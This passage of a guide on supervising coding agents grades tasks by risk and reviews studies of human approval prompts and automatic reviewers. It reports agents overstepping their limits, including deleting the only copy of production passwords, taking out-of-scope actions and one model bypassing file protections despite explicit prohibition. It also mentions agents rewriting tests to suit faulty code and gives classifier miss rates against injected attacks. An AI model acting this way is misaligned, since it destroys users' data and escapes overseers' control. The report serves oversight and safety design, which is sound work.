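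### Agents misjudge what they may do

The grid can also fail if a team grades the task it requested but the agent does something else. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some production passwords. The request seems small and easy to reverse, but three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

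When the request listed what Claude Code was allowed to do, it took no out-of-scope actions in the paired tests. When Qu and colleagues removed that list and changed nothing else, it took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of them. Users rarely write such a list, so the higher figure may be closer to normal use in this respect.

The rate also varied by coding agent, from 1.1% to 27.7% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenHands, which asks whether to continue, had much lower rates than three products that proceeded more freely.

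Lim and Neo's more recent tests found less overreach on average. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models they tested averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score. But results varied widely between situations, with rates for particular kinds of overreach ranging from 1% to 94%. One model, Kimi K3, kept bypassing file protections even after the project's instructions explicitly prohibited it, while the other two stopped.

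A team can answer much of this objection by grading what the agent is able to do as well as what the user asked for. Tidying the folder isn't a low-risk task if the agent can delete the only copy of the production passwords. The team could move the passwords elsewhere or make the file read-only, but Kimi K3 bypassed file protections, so the agent must also lack permission to remove them.

### People don't apply the grid consistently

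Developers may not currently base an agent's autonomy mainly on the risk of the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. If risk were the main factor, one might expect the activity to matter more.

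This is weaker evidence against the grid than it appears. An activity's name doesn't determine its risk, since "testing" can mean running a harmless check on a laptop or sending thousands of requests to the live shop. Some of the remaining 70.3% of the variation may also come from individual developers giving agents more freedom on some activities than on others. And the survey describes what people do, which may not be what they should do.

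In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Wu and colleagues report that the Microsoft developers they surveyed would accept less agent autonomy when the developers were responsible for the outcome. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more when developers actually use an agent. They advise teams to agree on which actions can proceed freely and which need approval, instead of leaving each developer to decide.

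Agreeing on the grades may be difficult too. Sufi, with help from an AI model, rated 148 tools that already had a draft class in Waghmare and Sufi's registry. Only 75 ratings matched the draft class, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who would see a change or who could reverse it. Two developers at the shop could agree that irreversible actions need approval and still disagree about whether running the refund script is irreversible.

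## Coding tasks graded, from renaming a variable to deploying to production

Developers who disagree about whether an action is irreversible may find it easier to start from ordinary tasks. The grades below assume a team like the online shop's, with automated tests, backups and version control (a system, usually Git, that stores every saved version of the code). Most of the tasks are riskier for a team without these safeguards.

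### The same rename in two places

Renaming a local variable, a name that one small part of a program uses for a value, can be a human-out-of-the-loop (HOOTL) task. For example, an agent might rename "x" to "deliveryFee" inside the function that adds up an order. If it misses a use, the program normally fails to compile or fails a test, and the developer can restore the old file from version control in seconds. At worst, the developer loses a few minutes.

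Renaming a variable is riskier in languages such as Python and JavaScript, where a missed use may stay hidden until someone runs that line. Version control can restore only committed work, so if the agent resets the project to clean up after itself, the developer's uncommitted changes are lost. For this reason, Anthropic gives auto mode's classifier information about which changes are uncommitted before it evaluates a command that could discard them.

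Suppose the agent renames a field in a public interface, the set of names that outside programs use to exchange data with the shop. A warehouse company's program and the shop's mobile app both read each order's "delivery_fee". The agent changes the name to "shipping_fee" and updates every use in the shop's codebase, so the code compiles and the tests pass. But the warehouse's program still looks for the old name, and may crash or treat the missing fee as zero.

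The shop can't fix this by updating everyone at once. Many systems include mobile apps or other companies' programs, so their parts can't all change together (Hodgson, 2023). Restoring the old name won't recover orders the warehouse missed, and it will break the program of any partner that has already switched.

Someone who knows which programs use the field should therefore approve the change before release (HITL). The agent can make the change much safer by adding "shipping_fee" while still sending "delivery_fee", which leaves only the later removal of the old name as a risk. If nothing outside the codebase reads the field and the shop replaces all its code at once, this rename is hardly riskier than the local one.

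### Tests, documentation and a bug fix on a branch

An AI can add a test with the human out of the loop, because a new test changes nothing that customers use and the team can delete it if it's wrong. Correcting the spelling in a guide for developers can also be done this way.

A person should still read any change to an existing test before the merge, because an agent may have rewritten the test to match faulty code. A person should also read changes to documentation that people will follow under pressure, such as the instructions for restoring the database.

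A bug fix on a separate branch is also easy to discard. If the agent breaks the checkout page there, the team can delete the branch before customers or colleagues notice. Nobody has to check each edit and test run if a sandbox restricts the agent's commands. OpenAI's Codex applies its sandbox limits to Git, test runners and package installers as well as to the agent's own file edits. Merging the branch is a separate step and needs its own grade.

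A branch protects only the code, though, not a live database that the agent's tests can reach. Some teams also put a preview of every branch online automatically. If the preview uses real customer data or live payment keys, the fix can do harm before anyone merges it, so the team should grade it as a deployment.

### Upgrading a package that other people wrote

Most programs depend on packages, pieces of software that outsiders write and publish. The agent may need to change only one version number to upgrade a package, but this can bring in thousands of lines of new code that nobody on the team has read.

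Installing a package can also run its code immediately. npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, used to run any installation scripts a package contained. Since version 12, released on 7 July 2026, npm runs these scripts only if the developer allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

Four days later, an attacker published a malicious version of jscrambler, a package with about 15,800 downloads a week. The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026) reports that the package's installation script started a program that searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and the settings files of AI coding tools. A developer who read the project's public source code first would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious files were only in the published package.

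npm's new default blocks that script, but it doesn't block every attack. The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026) describes malware in four other packages that ran when a program loaded them. An agent could have installed one safely and then started the malware by running the tests. The attackers had used the project's real release process, so the packages even carried valid proof of where they came from.

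The team can restore the old version number in seconds, but it can't undo the theft of keys, so it has to cancel and replace them. The AsyncAPI malware was designed to wipe a directory if someone cancelled a token it had stolen.

For a routine upgrade, HOTL is reasonable if the agent works in a sandbox that contains no secrets and the team avoids brand-new releases. GitHub's upgrade tool, Dependabot, waits until a version has been out for at least three days before proposing it, but proposes security fixes immediately. The security company Socket flagged the jscrambler release six minutes after publication, so a three-day wait would have been more than enough in that case. A person should give prior approval if the machine holds production keys or the agent proposes a package that the team has never used.

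### Login and payment code

A two-line change to the login code could let strangers into every account, and a similar change to the payment code could charge every customer twice. The team can quickly restore the old code and, with more effort, refund the charges, but it can't recover leaked data. Someone who understands the code should therefore read the diff before the merge (HITL), even if every test passes.

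Automated checks are also weaker here than in most of the codebase. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to releasing software gradually, warns against sending simulated traffic to a billing system, because the system might contact card companies and charge real customers. A team can leave the dangerous parts out of the test, but those parts then get less testing. An imitation payment service like StrongDM's would help if it is accurate.

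Some login faults can make a release look healthier. For example, if the login page starts accepting any password, fewer customers will see an error message.

A file's name is a poor guide to a task's grade. The colour of the "pay" button is set in the payment code, but getting the colour wrong is trivial. A general-purpose date function could determine when a customer's login expires, so a mistake in it could be more serious than the file name suggests.

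### Adding and dropping a database column

A database table is like a spreadsheet. In the shop's orders table, each row is an order and each column holds one fact about it, such as the delivery fee.

Adding a column is usually low-risk because the existing code doesn't use it. Barnett, in *Backward compatible database changes*, advises developers to let the new column be empty or give it a default value, since the old code might otherwise fail when it creates a row. If the column was a mistake, the team can remove it without losing any data it had before. HOTL is enough, although filling in millions of old rows can take hours and may slow the shop down.

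Dropping a database column destroys its data. It can also crash the running program, because some software reads the list of columns at startup and expects them all to remain. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* therefore spreads the job over three releases. The first makes the program ignore the column, the second drops the column, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it.

Developers usually make such changes with a migration, a script that alters the database and often includes an undo step. In GitLab's example, undoing the deletion of a column restores the column without its contents. When an agent describes a migration as reversible, that may therefore be true only of the database's structure.

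Renaming a column can fail the same way as renaming a public field, because some copies of the program may still be using the old name. The usual solution is expand and contract, which keeps the old form until the new one works. Suppose the shop wants to replace its yes-or-no column "refunded" with "refund status", which can also record whether the support staff or the script paid the customer. The table applies Barnett's six steps to this change.

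| Step | What changes at the shop | How to go back | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the database | The team adds an empty "refund status" column | Remove the new column | HOTL |
| Write to both | New refunds go into both columns | Reinstall the previous code; the old column is complete | HOTL |
| Copy old records | A script fills in the status of past orders | Correct the script and run it again | HOTL |
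| Read from the new column | The shop's pages and scripts use "refund status" | Read from "refunded", which is still up to date | HOTL |
| Stop writing to the old column | New refunds go only into "refund status" | Copy recent refunds back into "refunded" first | HOTL |
| Contract the database | The team deletes "refunded" | Restore a backup, if there is one | HITL |

Barnett's claim that a team can go back at any step without losing data is true only of the early steps, because the old column starts to go out of date at the fifth step and the sixth deletes it. Barnett waits a few days before deleting anything. A team that is still unsure can rename the old column first, so that a forgotten program that uses it fails visibly while the data is still there.

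The copying step can write wrong values without raising an error. *Expand-and-contract migrations*, a guide from the database tools company Prisma, replaces a "published" column on blog posts with a "status" column whose default is "draft". Without an extra instruction to correct them, all the posts that were already public would have become drafts. If the shop's default were "not refunded", customers who had already been refunded would appear to be owed money, and the refund script could pay them again. A person should compare a sample of old and new values before the shop relies on the new column.

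A coding agent can also skip the safe interval. Prisma's tool asks for confirmation before it plans a deletion, but a few extra words in the command can give that confirmation in advance. Prisma's ready-made prompt for delegating the job to an agent includes those words, along with an instruction to review the warning. The confirmation is therefore a human checkpoint only if a person gives it. The command that updates production runs every waiting migration, so if the agent has prepared both migrations, one command can add the new column and delete the old one while the shop's code still needs it. Prisma expects teams to release the two separately, and the shop could enforce this by refusing to merge the deletion until the new column has worked for several days.

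### How a staged rollout works

Google reports that most of its incidents begin when it releases a new program or changes a setting. Testing can't prevent all of them, because test systems never match production exactly. A staged rollout limits how many people a remaining fault can affect.

AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gave the US standards agency NIST a detailed account of its own process, written by the engineer Clare Liguori in 2020. A member of the team must approve each change before it merges. Software then carries out the release:

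1. The pipeline builds the program and tries it in several test environments, the last of which is as close to production as possible.
2. In a region with few requests, it installs the new version on "one box", such as a single machine, which usually handles no more than 10% of the traffic there. It waits at least an hour.
3. It updates the other machines gradually, usually replacing no more than a third at once so that the rest can handle the traffic.
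4. It waits at least 12 hours and then repeats the process in a busy region. Larger groups of regions follow, with at least two to four hours between them.

A typical change at AWS takes four or five working days to reach every region. The pipeline monitors errors, response times and the condition of the machines throughout the release. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline reinstalls the previous version and alerts the engineer on call, who often finds the rollback already under way. AWS avoids starting releases at night and on weekends, when engineers take longer to respond.

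Nobody watches most of these releases, so the deployment step is close to HOOTL. AWS can do this partly because the reviewer has already asked whether the tests are sufficient, whether the monitoring would reveal a problem and whether the team could roll the change back. A team that copies the automatic rollout but lets agents merge their own code loses that check. The online shop, with fewer tests and less practice, would do better with HOTL, where a person watches at least the early stages. AWS engineers watch actively when they must rush a release.

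Google recommends that the person watching choose a few measurements that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is less helpful because it can rise without affecting anyone. Google also compares the new version with the old one over the same period. If the shop compared Monday's orders with Sunday's, it might blame the release for an ordinary change in customers' habits.

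### How many people a faulty release reaches

A rough calculation shows how much the early stages help. Take a much larger shop, with a million customers using it at any moment, and multiply the number of people a faulty release reaches by the minutes it stays live:

- 1% of customers for 10 minutes: 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 user-minutes
- All customers for an hour: 1,000,000 × 60 = 60 million user-minutes

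The full release causes 600 times as much exposure. It reaches 100 times as many people, and it lasts six times as long.

Only some of the users who receive the new version will experience the fault. In Google's example, the new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. This spares most users but makes the fault harder to notice, since many other things could raise the overall error rate by one percentage point. Google therefore measures the two versions separately, which makes the 20% failure rate obvious.

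Even this comparison can miss rare faults. Suppose the 10,000 customers place 50 orders in those ten minutes, and the new version garbles one delivery address in 500. There is about a 10% chance that any of the 50 orders has a garbled address. The shop would need about 1,500 orders, or five hours at the same rate, for a 95% chance of at least one, and someone would still have to notice it. AWS can make its pipeline wait for a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time, but the 100 requests in its example would have only an 18% chance of including this fault.

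User-minutes are also a poor measure of harm that happens all at once. If a customer list is exposed, for example, a stranger may copy it within the first minute. Google says its own calculation doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks.

### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback reinstalls the previous program, but it doesn't unsend emails, reverse card payments or remove an app update from customers' phones.

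Rolling back can even cause a new failure if the old program can't read data the new one has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a version that starts to compress the data it saves. If the shop did this with its orders and rolled back an hour later, the old version couldn't read any order saved in that hour.

AWS avoids the problem by splitting such a change into two releases. The first, "Prepare", lets every server read both formats while they continue to write the old one. The second, "Activate", makes them write the new format. If something goes wrong after that, AWS can undo the second release because the prepared servers can still read everything. It can't safely undo both, so it checks that every server has received the first release, then usually waits a few days before starting the second.

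A very small code change can be dangerous. AWS describes two servers that signal each other every five seconds to show they are working. A developer changes one number in the code, raising the interval to ten seconds. During the rollout, servers running the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the updated servers as failed and disconnect from them. AWS says such faults are hard to find by reading code, and it tests for them by installing the new version on half of a test system, then on all of it, and then rolling it back.

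For the shop, a release that only changes how a page looks can stay human-on-the-loop. If the release writes data in a form that the old version can't read, a person should approve it first or have the agent split it into two releases.

### Actions that version control cannot recover

Version control doesn't cover live data such as the shop's orders, which the team can recover only from backups.

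An agent can also damage the code's history. Git allows a "force-push", which replaces the shared copy of a branch with the sender's own. Any colleagues' changes that the sender doesn't have disappear from the shared branch. Someone whose machine still holds the old copy can often restore them, but by then other people may have built on the wrong version. Force-pushing is harmless on a branch that only the agent uses, but Anthropic lists force-pushing to a shared branch among the actions that auto mode blocks by default.

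If the agent publishes a secret key, the team has to revoke it, because deleting the file leaves the key in the project's history and in any copies that strangers have made. GitHub made this faster in 2026 by letting people revoke more kinds of leaked credentials through its automated service. Revoking a key prevents further use of it but doesn't recover anything a thief has already taken with it.

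The agent shouldn't normally have permission for any of these actions. When there is a good reason for one, such as a customer asking the shop to erase their data, a person should approve the exact records (HITL). Anthropic is stricter about secrets and private code. Its classifier is meant never to approve sending them outside, so a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The grade is lower if the data is made up or the key has already expired.

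### One feature in a day

Suppose the shop decides to let customers choose their delivery day, with a $3 charge for Saturdays. The developer describes the feature, reads the agent's plan and approves it (human-in-the-loop).

For the next two hours the agent works on its own branch in a sandbox. It renames variables, writes the new page and runs the tests dozens of times. Nobody has to check these steps, so they are human-out-of-the-loop. A colleague will read the finished diff but won't see the commands the agent ran or the attempts it abandoned.

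The colleague starts reading at eleven and takes 40 minutes, because the feature changes what customers pay. The tests pass, but the colleague sees that a customer who switches from one Saturday to another pays the $3 twice. The agent corrects the code and adds a test, and the colleague approves the merge at half past twelve (HITL).

After lunch, the pipeline adds an empty "delivery day" column to the database and installs the new version with a feature flag turned off. The flag is a setting that controls whether customers see the feature. As AWS explains, the team can use it to turn the feature on gradually and turn it off again without a rollback.

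At two o'clock, the developer turns the feature on for 1% of customers and watches the results (HOTL). Twenty minutes later, those customers are completing 10% fewer orders than everyone else, so the developer turns it off. The agent finds that the calendar covers the "pay" button on small phones. The colleague approves the fix, and by four the feature is back on for 1%.

The developer keeps the feature limited to its current users overnight. Many AWS teams also avoid late-afternoon releases because some problems take hours to appear. If errors rise during the night, an alarm will turn the feature off and wake the engineer on call.

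Turning the feature off at twenty past two didn't cancel the Saturday deliveries that some customers had already paid for, so the warehouse still had to make them.

### The grades in one table

The tasks appear roughly in order of risk. Where a row has two modes, each is followed by the part of the task it covers.

| Task | How to undo it | Who could be harmed | Mode | What would change the grade |
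|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | Restore the file | The developer | HOOTL | Unsaved work in the project |
| Add tests or internal documentation | Delete them | The team, slightly | HOOTL | Weakening an existing test |
| Fix a bug on a branch | Delete the branch | Nobody outside the team before the merge | HOOTL in a sandbox | Access to live data |
| Upgrade a package | Restore the old version, but replace any stolen keys | Anyone whose data the keys protect | HOTL | A new package, or secrets on the machine |
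| Add a database column | Remove it | Customers, if the database slows down | HOTL | A very large table |
| Deploy to production | Roll back | Customers who receive the new version | HOTL | Data that the old version can't read |
| Rename a public field | Restore the name, but not the failed orders | Partners and app users | HITL | Keeping the old name as well |
| Change login or payment code | Restore the code and refund customers | Every customer | HITL | A change to appearance only |
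| Drop a database column | Restore a backup | Everyone who needs the data | HITL | A tested backup and several days without use |
| Delete live data, overwrite shared history or publish secrets | Partly or not at all | Customers, colleagues or the whole company | Ban; HITL for exceptions | Invented data or an expired key |

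## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

The riskiest tasks in that table require a person's approval. Approval protects the shop only if the person notices when something is wrong. Long before coding agents existed, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people would notice.

### Why people stop paying attention

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about plant operators and pilots whose work had been reduced to monitoring machines. Engineers had automated the work because machines did it better than the operators, then asked the operators to check that the machines were doing it well. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could keep watching for rare events for only about half an hour. Operators also stop checking equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

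Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for checking an automatic system less often than one should and missing a failure as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it affects experts as well as novices, and that it is more likely when the system is very reliable. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation failed more often, though they still noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours, such as pilots, tend to underestimate the chance of any failure. People may therefore supervise a coding agent less carefully as it becomes more reliable.

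A permission prompt stops the agent until the developer responds, but the developer may still approve an action without paying attention to it. Plant managers had tried something similar when they made operators write readings in a log. That takes more thought than clicking "approve", yet Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If the same thing happens with coding agents, people will miss many dangerous requests, and they will miss more as harmless ones pile up. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems ask for approval while the agent is running, and rated this the most mentally tiring kind of control for the user.

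### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the most direct test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and answer permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

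Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
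|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and one of these testers would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110. The classifier alone stopped 937, so adding a tester would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. At their catch rate for the whole set, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

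Even a weak check can be worthwhile when a mistake would be very expensive. If an action has a 2% chance of destroying data worth $200,000, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of such errors saves $544 per review on average. If auto mode also checks the action, the reviewer raises the share of errors caught by only about 0.6 percentage points, which is worth about $23 per review. That would still cover 15 minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, and answering a prompt takes seconds. For a mistake that costs $20 to repair, the same extra check is worth about a fifth of a cent.

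Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with the older research. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the research company randomized when the dangerous command appeared, which would have dealt with this problem.

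### What the testers didn't have

Anthropic, which makes auto mode, paid for this comparison. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled the ones Anthropic built the classifier to block.

The testers also had no project of their own at stake. Someone who knows that a machine exists only for a study might approve anything to finish, but be much more careful with a command that could erase their own work. People who know they are being evaluated may also try harder than usual. The lack of stakes probably matters more, so 13.6% may be too low for developers at work. But even if real stakes tripled the figure to 41%, people would still catch less than half as many of the commands as the classifier did.

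More seriously, the experiment couldn't test the best argument for human approval, which is that people know things the agent doesn't. The testers had no colleagues in customer support and no memory of forty refunds made by phone. The danger was also visible in the commands themselves, which probably made them easier for software to catch than the shop's refund script would be.

Anthropic gives no figures for harmless prompts in the same sessions. Without them, a detection rate is hard to interpret, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier test suggests that it wasn't refusing everything. The testers have no comparable figure, so some of their 143 refusals may have come from people who also refused many harmless prompts.

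The programmer Simon Willison agrees with the main conclusion that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would like more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Limiting access makes sense whatever the experiment found, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad command.

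### A simulated day with 18 requests

The nearest independent experiment used everyday tasks and people from outside the software industry, so it isn't a replication. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

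One group had to approve every action. They blocked 59.6% of the seven out-of-scope actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while a developer may see only a line of code. More than a third of the requests were out of scope, so participants who paid attention soon found one to refuse. There were also only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. If these explanations are right, people can do a lot better than 13.6% when requests are few, readable and often worth refusing.

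However, refusing an action isn't quite the same as noticing a danger. In this group, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because they welcomed it. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the remaining actions.

For a second group, an AI model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that were out of scope. People in this group approved 46.1% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people become stricter when they receive fewer prompts.

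A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. Each rule could allow a whole category of action, such as spending money, forbid it, or require the assistant to ask first. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved about two-thirds of the out-of-scope requests they received. Some had said in advance that the assistant should never take a particular action, but when 56 such actions came up for approval, people approved 24.

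All three groups reported a high sense of control, although the third blocked much less than the first. A developer who feels in control of an agent may also be mistaken. However, Yan's participants risked no real money or data, and none were developers, so the exact rates may not apply to coding.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its severity scale to grade flagged sessions from real Claude Code use in May and June 2026, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

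These people were working on real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Auto mode could therefore have a lower percentage of seriously harmful sessions but slightly more of them in total. For example, if there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, then about six manual sessions (6.3% of 100) and seven auto mode sessions (2.4% of 300) would contain serious harm.

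Developers also chose their own mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so those who turned it on may have had more experience or safer projects. Or they may have given the agent harder work, in which case the comparison understates auto mode's advantage.

In manual sessions, standing rules let some commands run without a prompt, and these include broad rules that auto mode suspends. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a default setting than for finding out whether people catch dangerous requests.

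### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which put the figure at 93% in an earlier article. Many users may click "yes" without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most requests deserve approval.

A reviewer who refuses more requests doesn't necessarily catch more dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those five and approve 99.5% of the requests. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would approve 97% and would probably let all five dangerous ones through.

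A reviewer can approve nearly every request in ordinary use and still catch most dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample from the company's own use, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, yet denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a separate safety test. IMDA advises treating very few refusals as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. That is a sensible reason to look further, but a well-behaved agent would also lead to few refusals. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence than any approval rate because the experimenters knew which prompt each tester should have refused.

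Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans may hold their attention better because they come up less often, are written in ordinary language and concern what the developer wants. The comparison doesn't show how well users spot danger, though, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different approach, even when the plan is safe. The 39% rejection rate does suggest that developers still read some of what an agent shows them.

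Some approval prompts don't include enough information for even a careful reader to judge the action, which gives people little reason to spend time on them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

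Many developers also avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have no careful manual approval for an automatic reviewer to replace.

### How often automatic reviewers miss

Automatic reviewers make mistakes too, and their makers have published several estimates of how often. All the rows below come from tests that Anthropic or OpenAI ran or commissioned.

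| Who reported it | What the reviewer had to stop | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 overreaching actions from employees' real sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | The 1,053 commands in the August experiment | 11% |
| Anthropic | Attacks that Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
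| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

The table can't show whose reviewer is better, because no two rows use the same cases. The tests with invented cases measure only how well a reviewer handles dangers that somebody thought of. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, partly addressed this limitation by keeping some attacks secret from Anthropic. The improved version of auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

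The 17% miss rate is the most realistic figure, because those 52 actions came from agents doing ordinary work. It is also the least precise, because it is based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed auto mode since then, so the current rate may be lower.

Some of those 52 cases are in Anthropic's set because an employee refused the action at the time, and others because someone or something flagged it afterwards. So developers working on their own projects do catch some dangerous requests. But we can't tell from the set what share they catch, because it wouldn't include actions that went unnoticed.

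Independent tests are scarce. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to Yan's summary, it missed some actions it should have stopped. Real requests are often ambiguous, but probably less often than in a test designed to be difficult.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. It tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the reviewer works, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off. The Codex result is more informative about automatic review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction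 of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### What developers do as they gain experience

Developers may stop approving each action because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence for this. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for newer users.

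Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them and stepping in when needed, which would be a move from HITL to HOTL. The news site The Decoder instead wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers, since the rate of interruption nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without one.

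People may interrupt more often without catching more dangerous actions. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt in each turn. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

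Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found a similar pattern in their reasons for stepping in. About 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most of this supervision protects the quality of the work, which is valuable, but a developer who steers an agent well may still miss a command that deletes a database.

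Wu and colleagues also found that, of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. A team therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewers will also read permission prompts closely.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action in the survey less carefully than other developers did.

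Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse sensitive actions.

These are self-reported habits, and approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer who has seen the same test command fifty times has little reason to study it again. People also seem to give somewhat more attention to the requests that matter more. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% said they often approved without close review, the lowest share in the survey, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

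Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's entire C drive.

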